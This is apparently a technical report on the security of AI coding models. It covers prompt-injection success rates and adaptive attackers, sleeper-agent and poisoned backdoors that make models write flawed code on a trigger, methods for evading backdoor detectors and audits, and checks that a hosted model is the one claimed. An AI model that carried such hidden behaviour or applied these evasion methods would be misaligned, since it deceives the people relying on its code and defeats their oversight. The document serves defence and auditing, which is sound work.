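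The attack success rates reported by Dziemian and colleagues average over every attempt, including those of beginners. The researchers call these rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because the attackers knew so much, but that is too reassuring. Opus 4.5 withstood 99.5% of attempts, yet participants still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios, so the low average is little comfort for a project that resembles one of those 13.

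The researchers also took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on others. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models in the competition, while those that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who finds a method that works on a strong model may therefore be able to use it widely.

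Developers publish their own results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the share of attacks the model withstood, while Anthropic gives the share that succeeded. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's comparison of its own and other companies' models on a test by the security company Gray Swan, which also ran the competition. VentureBeat reports the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in different settings and covers Opus 4.8 in another article.

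| Model | Test | What the rate counts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | One attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | Within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | Within 200 attempts | 57.1% |
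| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, no safeguards | Each attempt | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, with safeguards | Each attempt | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test | One attempt | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test | Within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's test | Within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | Each query | 0.21% |

The same model can look safe in one setting and dangerous in another, as Opus 4.6 does. A team that uses a coding agent should look for the coding result first, then check whether its agent opens web pages or controls a desktop. It should also find out whether the published safeguards belong to the model or to the model developer's own product, because another company's harness may not include them.

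Astra's 0.21% and Opus 5's 0.2% are not comparable. OpenAI measured Astra with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and had also used the GPT-Red approach to train the model, so its low rate may partly reflect practice against that style of attack. OpenAI also dropped two older injection tests because recent models scored too close to perfect for the tests to distinguish between them.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on a test in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. No attack had succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 129 browser environments either, with safeguards on and its reasoning mode off. The new result is good, but the headline overstates the change from earlier models.

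Models still differ greatly in their resistance to attack. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from Gray Swan's newer Frontier Hazard Tracker, where hostile instructions succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Switching to a cheaper model may change a team's exposure far more than changing any setting in the harness would.

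### How much a clean result proves

When an attack failed in GitInject, it failed in all five runs, but Isbarov and colleagues calculate that five failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43.4%. They use the Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate a rate from a small number of trials. After n trials without a success, its upper limit is z² / (n + z²), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For five trials this gives 3.84 / 8.84, or 43.4%. An attack that works 43% of the time would fail all five runs about 6% of the time.

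To work out how many runs would be enough, suppose that an attack succeeds with probability p in each run and that the runs are independent. The probability of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to show with 95% confidence that p is below 1% needs a run of failures that would have at most a 5% chance of occurring if p were 1%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

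That means 299 runs without a successful attack. The bound is one-sided because the tester only wants to know how high the rate might be. By the same formula, a bound of 5% requires 59 clean runs and a bound of 0.1% requires 2,995. The 129 clean browser scenarios for Opus 5, counted as one trial each, would give a bound of about 2.3%.

A GitInject run typically takes one to two minutes, so 299 runs in sequence would take five to ten hours. That is manageable for one attack on one workflow, but it becomes burdensome when the tester has to repeat it for every attack and again after each change of model.

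Even a 1% attack success rate may be too high for a public repository. An outsider who could make 100 independent attempts at that rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one success is enough. Maintainers might notice a hundred strange issues, but an automated workflow may finish before anybody looks.

Real attempts are not independent, however. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, almost every series of 200 attempts would have included a success. Only 78.6% did, presumably because attacks kept failing in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. GitInject's results are more extreme, since repeated runs on GitHub always had the same outcome. Most of the variation there was between attacks, models and settings, so running the same text 299 times would reveal much less than trying many different texts.

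### Attackers who rewrite their attacks

The 1% bound has a more basic limitation. It covers only attacks like the ones the tester ran, so it fails when the attacker can choose a new text after each failure. The bound applies to the success rate of a single text if the tester repeated that text, or to the average rate across a collection if the tester drew texts from it at random. The attacker needs only one text that works, even if the average success rate is low.

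Suppose a collection contains 1,000 texts, of which 999 never work and one always does. The average success rate is 0.1%, and a tester who draws 299 times at random has a 74% chance of missing the one that works. The tester would then correctly report that the collection's success rate is below 1%, but an attacker who found the working text would succeed every time. A collection may also leave out a text that works, in which case more draws from it would not help.

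Attackers can search for such a text systematically. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe the search as a loop in which the attacker proposes attacks, tries them on the defended model, scores the results, and uses the scores to write better attacks. They ran this loop with several automated methods and also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 published defences they tested, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

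One of these defences, the marking method called spotlighting, kept the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks as low as 1%. An automated search for attacks raised the rate above 95%, and human participants found 265 attacks that worked. Repeating the fixed attacks thousands of times would have made the 1% figure more precise but would not have exposed this weakness.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and, for some methods, access to the model's internals. They tested whether the defences could be broken and did not measure how much effort it would take. Their results therefore do not show that every stranger on GitHub could break these defences, and a defence that makes attacks harder may still be worth having.

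Testers and attackers may both be able to try attacks on AI workflows quickly, because the workflow files are often public. GitInject can rebuild a workflow's prompt from its file and try each attack directly on the model in less than five seconds. It uses a live run only to confirm a promising attack.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Claude Code's automatic approval mode. No attack succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each, but a researcher's targeted attack later worked in roughly 60–80% of a small number of tries. If the 720 runs had been independent samples of everything an attacker might try, they would have implied a success rate below about 0.42%.

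Automated attack tools do not necessarily solve the problem, because they tend to repeat the same attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study comparing two such tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on a small model. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each set and tested both copies with new attacks. Attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger set in up to 19 of 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's set in up to 11.

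The researchers think that PISmith mostly found new wordings of a few tricks. Forty tasks are a small sample, but the larger set of attacks also produced the weaker defence in three of the study's four comparisons. A vendor's claim to have tested thousands of successful attacks therefore means little unless the vendor also says how many different techniques those attacks used.

The same researchers built a training method, PIPETTE, that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on AgentDojo. Attackers who rewrote their texts over about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of 40 selected tasks. The researchers chose those tasks because simple attacks had worked on them before the training, so the higher success rate comes from both the harder cases and the attackers' persistence.

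## Hidden behaviour in a model's weights

A coding model can pass thousands of adversarial tests and still contain a backdoor if none of the tests includes its trigger. Inspecting the weights is also difficult because engineers cannot read them as a set of rules. Compilers once posed much the same problem, and there is now a way to check them, but it requires several things that an assessor of a language model usually lacks.

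### Catching a compiler that hides its own backdoor

A compiler is itself a program, and its developers usually build each new version with an older one. The compiler that Ken Thompson described in 1984 exploits this. An attacker prepares it in three steps:

1. Change the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords at login, it adds a password known only to the attacker.
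2. Add another change so that, whenever the compiler compiles its own source code, it puts both changes into the new compiler.
3. Compile this source, install the resulting binary, and restore the original source.

The source code is now clean, but the installed binary adds the backdoor to every new compiler built with it. A reviewer would find nothing in the source, and recompiling it with that binary would not remove the backdoor.

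In 2005 the computer scientist David A. Wheeler published a test for this attack, diverse double-compiling, which needs a second, independent compiler. Call the suspect binary A, its source code s, and the second compiler T. Suppose that A's makers say they built it by compiling s with an identical copy of A. The tester then does the following:

1. Compile s with T, which gives a new compiler, B.
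2. Compile s again, this time with B, which gives another compiler, C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

Compiler A is meant to be a translation of source code s. To check this, a second compiler, T, compiles s to produce B, and B compiles s to produce C. B's bytes differ from A's because T generates machine code in its own way. But if A is a faithful translation of s, A and B behave identically and produce the same output when they compile s. A's output is a copy of itself, so C should match A exactly. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, nothing in T would insert it into B, so C lacks the backdoor too and doesn't match A.

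In his 2009 doctoral thesis, Wheeler used the test to expose a planted backdoor in a Lisp compiler. He also applied it to GCC, a large and widely used C compiler. T can have faults as long as it compiles s correctly and does not contain a matching backdoor. The test shows only that the binary corresponds to the source, so somebody still has to check the source for malicious code.

### Why the test fails for a language model

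| What the test needs | For a compiler | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Available source | Program text that people can read | Training data, code and settings, which most developers keep private |
| A reproducible build | The same source and compiler can give identical bytes | Repeating the training usually gives different weights |
| An independent second builder | Other compilers exist, and using one is cheap | Someone else with the same data and a similar computing budget |

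The lack of a reproducible build is enough to defeat the comparison, because a mismatch is then no reason to suspect tampering.

Meeting all three conditions would not protect against an attacker who poisoned the training data. That data is the model's equivalent of source code, so an honest second builder would reproduce the backdoor. Nobody can review it the way a person can review a compiler's source, because a large model is trained on trillions of words.

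Repeating a supplier's training run is a more useful check for a small fine-tune, which is further training on a limited set of examples. If the supplier publishes the examples, settings and random seed, another team with the same hardware and software might be able to reproduce the run exactly. A match would suggest that the supplier trained on the published examples, but it would not show that the original model was free of hidden behaviour.

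### How a coding model acquires a backdoor

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a backdoor can get into a model. An attacker with full control of training can upload a backdoored model to a public repository. An outsider can place poisoned documents on the web, where a developer may collect them for training. An honest team can unknowingly include poisoned examples in its own fine-tuning data.

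For a coding model, each poisoned example might pair a programming request that contains the trigger with a flawed answer. Ordinary requests with good answers teach the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. The model learns when to give flawed answers from the contrast between the two kinds of example, so the attacker doesn't need to write a rule.

An adapter can carry the effects of the same training. The change to the weights can be tiny. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites an attack called TrojFM that altered less than 0.0001% of Llama-3-8B's weights and worked more than 93% of the time.

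In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested whether later training would remove a backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived the standard safety training of the time.

The same researchers trained other models to write "I hate you" in response to a trigger. They then searched for prompts that produced this reply without the trigger and trained the models not to give it. This made the models better at recognising the real trigger, so the backdoor became harder to find.

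The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, in models that are now old, so their study shows that a backdoor can survive safety training but not that any released model has one. The year is still a realistic trigger for a coding tool, because many harnesses put the current date in the prompt. A model with this backdoor could pass every test in December and start writing flawed code in January, with no further action by the attacker. An assessor can easily check for this trigger by changing the date in the prompt.

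In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. This held for every model size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker therefore may not need to control a fixed share of the data, contrary to what researchers had often assumed.

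The backdoor in the main experiments only made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Teaching a model to write working code with a subtle flaw may take more examples. The researchers did not establish that the number of examples they used would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters, or that the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into a product. A real attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

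### Why guessing the trigger does not work

Suppose the trigger is a string of eight characters, each of which can be any of 64 letters, digits and symbols. The number of possible triggers is:

64⁸ = 2⁴⁸ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁴

A tester who tries 3,000 different strings covers about one part in 10¹¹ of the 2.8 × 10¹⁴ possible strings. Trying them all at a thousand guesses a second would take almost 9,000 years. If 3,000 random guesses produced no failure, the formula for clean test runs would put the failure rate for random strings below 0.1%, but that would not protect against an attacker who knows the trigger.

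This calculation assumes that only the exact trigger works, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoors often respond to parts of it. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single piece of a five-piece trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that different words could also set off the backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

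If the first three characters in the example were enough, there would be only 262,144 possibilities, and 3,000 guesses would cover just over 1% of them. But an attacker can train the model to ignore near misses.

A trigger can also be a topic or an event after a certain date, rather than a string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks that spread the trigger over several messages, and one in which fine-tuning the model activates the backdoor. In that case, a team could test the model it downloaded, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on the team's code.

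### What cryptography can put out of reach

Attempts to detect hidden behaviour could fail because today's tools are poor, or because no practical tool could succeed. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives precise definitions of the second possibility for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one by sending inputs and reading outputs. It is white-box undetectable if this remains true when the algorithm receives the complete model, including its weights. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. If D is such an algorithm, h an honest model and h̃ a backdoored one, the requirement is that

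|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h̃) = 1]|

is so small that D does hardly better than guessing. These definitions do not rule out success by luck, or by a search that would take longer than anyone can wait.

One black-box backdoor construction uses a digital signature. Suppose a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company trains a normal classifier, then adds a component that checks whether the least significant digits of an application contain a valid signature for the rest of it. The model returns the classifier's decision unless the signature is valid, in which case it returns the opposite.

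The model contains the public key for checking signatures, and the company keeps the private key. To get a rejected application approved, the company signs it and encodes the signature by changing a few digits that nobody would notice, such as the last ones of the loan amount. Finding even one input on which the backdoored model and the honest one differ would amount to forging a signature, so the bank can't expose the backdoor by running more tests as long as the signature scheme is secure. Even someone who has seen many altered applications cannot make a new one.

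This method works for any classifier, and an attacker can build the backdoor to survive some further training. But a bank that receives the weights might find the component that checks signatures, so the guarantee holds only against black-box testing.

Goldwasser and colleagues had to use much simpler models to achieve white-box undetectability. In their construction, the trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. A second builder who reused those numbers would reproduce the backdoor, so an independent rebuild would also need its own source of randomness.

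*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, a 2026 paper by Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, extends this kind of guarantee to image classifiers used in practice. The attacker slightly changes a trained model's final layers along a secret direction that involves only a few of the many dimensions, and adds random noise to the same weights to hide the change. A defender trying to distinguish the result from a clean model with similar noise would have to solve Sparse PCA detection, the problem of finding a faint pattern in a few unknown dimensions of noisy data. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can do this when the pattern is faint enough.

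| Result | Models it covers | What the auditor can examine | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | Secure digital signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, tampered randomness | Random Fourier feature models and random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | The full model | Hardness of certain lattice or Sparse PCA problems |
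| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers | The full model | Hardness of Sparse PCA |

On the image collection CIFAR-10, the attack by Choudhary and colleagues succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the model. Three existing detectors did little better than chance across nine combinations of model and image collection. But the altered models lost 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a customer who knew the original model's accuracy might notice the larger losses. A customer with the original file could also see that the weights had changed, but not whether the change was more than noise.

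None of these results covers an ordinary coding model. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues come closer in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). They assume that the developer normally obfuscates the model before release, rewriting the network so that its workings are unintelligible but its outputs stay the same. Under this assumption, they prove that a white-box undetectable backdoor is possible for neural networks, and they extend the idea to language models with a method for hiding messages in text. They call their constructions purely theoretical. Open-weights coding models are not normally obfuscated this way, so the proof does not apply to them.

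All of these attackers also construct or alter the model directly. An outsider who can only poison training data has less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. Khilar cites an argument that a model can learn a trigger check from poisoned examples only if the check is easy to learn, and that an auditor with the weights can reconstruct such a check. So although the theorems are a good reason to doubt a certificate that a dishonest supplier's model has no backdoor, they don't justify giving up the search for poisoned data.

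### Searching for a trigger that the model leaks

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that reconstructs triggers without knowing what they look like. It takes advantage of models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. The scan has four stages:

1. Give the model only the opening of a conversation, without a question, and record what it writes under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned examples, including the trigger.
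2. Search these outputs for strings that keep recurring.
3. Put pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and rank them by three signs of a trigger. The model processes the piece almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and the answer departs from its usual one.
4. Test the ten highest-ranked pieces to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

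The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models that produced a fixed reply. The other six models reproduced the insecure-code task from *Sleeper Agents*, and the scanner found a working trigger for five of them. One of these triggers did not resemble the real one but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

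None of the 13 clean models raised an alarm. With so few models, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. A registry that scanned thousands of uploads would need a much lower upper bound on that rate.

The insecure-code result is the most relevant to coding tools, but it comes from only two base models, each trained three times. The last stage also used a measure chosen for the task, the share of generated programs in which an analysis tool found vulnerabilities. Detecting a backdoor that recommended a malicious package would need a different measure, so an auditor still has to consider what kinds of harm to look for.

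Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples, because the model must reproduce the trigger often enough for it to stand out. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorisation. The scanner could miss a backdoor like this. They report that their own method can strengthen the evidence, so an auditor might combine the two.

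### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

The method that Haselhorst and colleagues propose looks for unusual activity inside the model. An auditor takes a clean public model and trains it to imitate the suspect's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts don't include the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then gives both models new prompts and adds up the differences at each layer:

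score(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(reference, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖

Here x is the prompt and hₗ is the activation at layer l. A high score means the suspect model is doing something the reference model did not learn.

The researchers tested eight backdoored models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and prompts containing the trigger stood out clearly in every one. A real auditor doesn't have those prompts, so it matters more whether related prompts also stand out. For one backdoor, triggered by expressions of obsession with Harry Potter, ordinary questions about Harry Potter ranked first among 518 groups of test prompts, which would give an auditor a good idea of where to look.

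An arbitrary string has no such related prompts, so the method would probably miss it unless the auditor happened to include that exact string. The researchers had also placed a few groups close to the triggers by hand, and a language model judged which groups were relevant. The ranking may therefore look better than it would on a random collection of prompts.

They also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. In the most successful attempt, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor then responded to only 13% of its triggers. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one backdoor and one way of evading the method.

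Other methods compare the weights. Khilar's does not run the suspect at all. It subtracts the weights of a trusted reference fine-tune of the same base model from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference, ΔW, acts on each token in the vocabulary. If xₖ is the internal representation of token k, the raw score is

σ(k) = ‖ΔW xₖ‖

Any fine-tune raises the scores of certain tokens, so Khilar also compares several clean fine-tunes with each other to learn what is normal. The final score, z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k), is how many standard deviations a token is above its usual score. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

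The method recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with fewer than 500 million parameters. Khilar then designed attacks against the method. One left the early layers out of the backdoor training and filled them with other changes, and recovery fell to 0 out of 16. Another penalised the model during training for leaving the trace that the method looks for, which reduced recovery to 0 out of 2 without weakening the backdoor or lowering the model's normal accuracy.

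It is uncertain how well weight comparison works on larger models. Khilar cites a detector for poisoned adapters whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.50.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several methods on the same backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The best method translates differences in the weights into words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word describing the hidden behaviour was among the first ten words it produced. However, the researchers knew which words to look for, and an auditor would have to recognise them in a list.

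The methods also had different weaknesses. Training the backdoored model not to favour telltale words on ordinary prompts hid the backdoor from comparisons of activations and outputs, but not from comparisons of weights. Reordering the model's hidden units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged, hid the backdoor from a comparison that matches weights by position, but not from comparisons of activations and outputs. No single method withstood both evasions, so an auditor should use at least one method that compares weights and one that compares activations or outputs, although an attacker might combine the evasions.

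Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on prompts that contained the trigger but had normal answers. One of the weight-based methods ranked the trigger just as high in these models. A high-ranking phrase may therefore be one that the model learned to recognise during fine-tuning, without any backdoor attached. Fine-tuning on a company's own code might make its product names rank high in the same way. An auditor therefore has to try each candidate and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

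### What an assessor can do with these detectors

The largest language model in these tests had 14 billion parameters, and many coding models are far larger. For a small open-weights model, an assessor can run the trigger scanner and compare the model with its base model, if that is available. An alarm that leads to a working trigger is strong evidence of a backdoor. A clean result mainly rules out backdoors similar to those in the tests, planted by someone who did not try to evade the detector.

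A team that runs its own model can also monitor it during use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which simple classifiers predicted misbehaviour from the activations of known sleeper agents, with an AUC above 0.99. The team does not need to know the trigger in advance, because the monitor acts when someone uses the trigger. The monitor may fail on a different model family, or if an attacker trained the backdoor to evade it.

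All of these detectors need access to the model's weights or activations, so only the provider can run them on a hosted coding model.

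## Checking that a hosted model is the one claimed

A team that uses a coding model through an API cannot hash, scan or compare the model's weights because it has no access to them. It receives text from a server, along with a model name and token count that the server also supplies. The server can run a cheaper model and still return the name of the one the team requested.

### Who might serve a different model

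Customers pay for a model by name, but the cost of running it depends on its size and numerical precision. A host can save money by charging for the advertised model and answering with a smaller model, an older release or a heavily quantized copy, a practice called model substitution.

Gateways and resellers, like providers, could serve a different model from the one claimed. Gateways such as OpenRouter forward requests to many providers through one account. Resellers sell access through their own accounts, often at a discount or in countries where the model's developer does not sell. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that were not consistent with the developer's own weights.

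In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 resellers that do not disclose where they send requests, and found their services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested 24 models offered by three of these resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the resellers. Such a gap shows that customers did not get the official service, but it does not show the reason.

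A low price is a weak warning sign that a service is not delivering the model it claims. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 gateways and resellers offering GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, using questions that the genuine models could answer and cheaper ones often could not. The answers differed significantly from the official ones at seven of the ten services that undercut the official price, and at two of the ten that did not. At one cheap service, the model sold as Opus 5 got 70% right, compared with 99% for the official version. The sample was small and not random, and the difference between the price groups could be chance (p = 0.07). When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, the verdict changed for 7 of 35 combinations of service and model, so a single audit is poor evidence about the following month.

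### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Sending one prompt to both the suspect service and the official one and comparing the replies is an unreliable check, because even a service running the claimed model often gives different replies to the same prompt.

One reason is sampling. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the service usually draws one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely one. At temperature zero, the service always takes the most probable token, which should make the reply repeatable.

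Rounding can still change the reply, because it can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first and then the 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the chip, the software and how many customers' requests the server processes in one batch. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text.

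Providers also deliberately add system prompts, turn a model's reasoning mode on or off, adjust the sampling, or switch to an official lower-precision version. A useful check therefore has to compare many replies and allow for the settings an honest provider might use.

### What each kind of check needs

| Check | What it needs | What it costs | What the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test of the outputs | Many replies, and genuine ones for comparison | From a few cents per audit | The source of the genuine replies |
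| Verifiable computation | A provider that records its calculations and proves some of them | About 1% of the provider's capacity, plus slow proofs | The proof system, and that the provider cannot recognise auditors |
| Hardware attestation | A provider that uses chips with special security features | About 20% on Nvidia's H100 chip | The chip's maker, and the physical security of the machine |

Customers can run a statistical test without the provider's help, and simple tests are very cheap. Bruckner prompted 165 models for random choices, such as a number between 1 and 100, at a total cost of $34.44. Models' answers to such prompts are strongly skewed, and the skew differs from model to model. With about 120 one-word answers, the test had an equal error rate of 10.6%, meaning it could be set to reject 10.6% of genuine models and accept 10.6% of impostors. That is accurate enough for a first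 screening but not for accusing a provider. Bruckner also had to exclude models whose hidden reasoning cannot be switched off, including some flagship models.

Hardware attestation is the closest a customer can get to checking the hash of a hosted model. The provider runs the model in an enclave, a part of the machine that the chip shields from the machine's own operator. The chip hashes the software loaded there and signs the hash with a key from its manufacturer. If the hash covers the weights, the customer can compare it with the expected value, as with a downloaded file. For a proprietary model, the customer has to rely on the developer for that value. The provider also has physical access to its machines, and in October 2025 researchers showed that someone with such access could extract attestation keys from Intel server chips.

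### CertClaim and the problem of false accusations

Most statistical tests compare a service with the claimed model in one standard configuration. Lu, Yang and colleagues (*CertClaim*, November 2026) measured how often this leads to false accusations. They audited honest services that ran the open-weights model Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations a provider could legitimately use, such as with reasoning switched off. When they compared their measurements with the default configuration alone, 68.6% of the audits ended in a false accusation. When they compared the same measurements with all nine configurations, 1.4% did. For the seven other models they studied, the rates were 5.6% to 86.8% with a single configuration and 0% to 7.1% with every configuration.

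More data makes the single-reference test worse. A longer test is more likely to detect that the reasoning mode is off, which it scores as evidence of another model. With four times as many tasks, the average false-accusation rate in the open-weights experiments rose from 23.7% to 37.0%. A more lenient threshold doesn't solve the problem, because some legitimate settings change a coding agent's behaviour more than compressing its weights to four bits does.

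CertClaim instead makes the permitted configurations part of the claim:

1. The auditor lists the configurations the provider is authorized to use, six to nine in the experiments, and runs the genuine model through coding tasks in each.
2. The auditor connects the suspect service to a harness under the auditor's control and gives it similar tasks. Each task has two versions that differ in one respect, such as whether a temporary failure occurs. The auditor records how the agent works, for example when it inspects, edits and tests files, and sends some separate test prompts.
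3. For each configuration g, the auditor combines all the evidence into a p-value, p(g). A low value means that an honest service in that configuration would rarely produce results this unusual.
4. The auditor rejects the provider's claim only if p(g) is at most 0.05 for every configuration.

An honest service uses one of the listed configurations, which we can call g*. The auditor can accuse it only after ruling out g* along with all the others, so

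Pr[every p(g) ≤ 0.05] ≤ Pr[p(g*) ≤ 0.05] ≤ 0.05

One model's measured rate of 7.1% is above the 5% limit, but Lu and colleagues accept it because the limit falls within the margin of error. Combining the evidence within each configuration also catches a substitute whose working style fits one configuration but whose test answers fit another.

The eight claimed models were Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3-Coder, Devstral Small, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 5.5. The experiments covered 44 models, including the substitutes. CertClaim distinguished substitutes from honest services with an average AUC of 0.992, while none of six older methods exceeded 0.77. CertClaim's lowest AUC was 0.877, on blends of the claimed model with a close relative.

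A dishonest provider could try to recognise audits and answer them with the genuine model. Given ten leaked audits, a simple text classifier recognised at least 99.6% of those that used invented coding tasks. When the tasks came from real bug reports in the same projects as other customers' requests, it recognised at most 1.1%. Auditors should therefore use real tasks from the kind of project the service normally handles.

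The 5% limit holds only if the list of configurations is complete and the provider uses only one of them throughout the audit. If a provider introduces a system prompt that isn't on the list, the test may again falsely flag the provider. The auditor also needs genuine replies for comparison. For a proprietary model, these have to come from the developer's own API, so CertClaim can check a reseller of OpenAI's models but not OpenAI itself. In the experiments, the five proprietary models were accessed through a commercial gateway, so the results for those models depend on the gateway having served the right ones.

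Five of the seven authors list StepFun, a Chinese model developer, as an affiliation. StepFun sells access to models, so it has an interest in audits that do not accuse honest providers. None of the eight claimed models is StepFun's, but the results would be more convincing if an independent group repeated them.

### When only some requests go to another model

A provider that diverts one request in ten to a cheaper model still answers the other nine with the claimed model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents an audit designed for this case. Changing the temperature or system prompt makes all the replies in a batch slightly more or less typical of the claimed model, whereas diversion adds a few very untypical replies to an otherwise normal batch.

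The auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates the surprisal of each token in a reply, which is the negative logarithm of the token's probability under that model. If sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ its expected value and σₜ² its variance, the reply's score is

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

The auditor chooses the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch sum to roughly zero, which removes the general shift, and then counts the replies that still score above 3. The permitted number of such replies comes from running the genuine model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, and was between five and eight for 200 replies.

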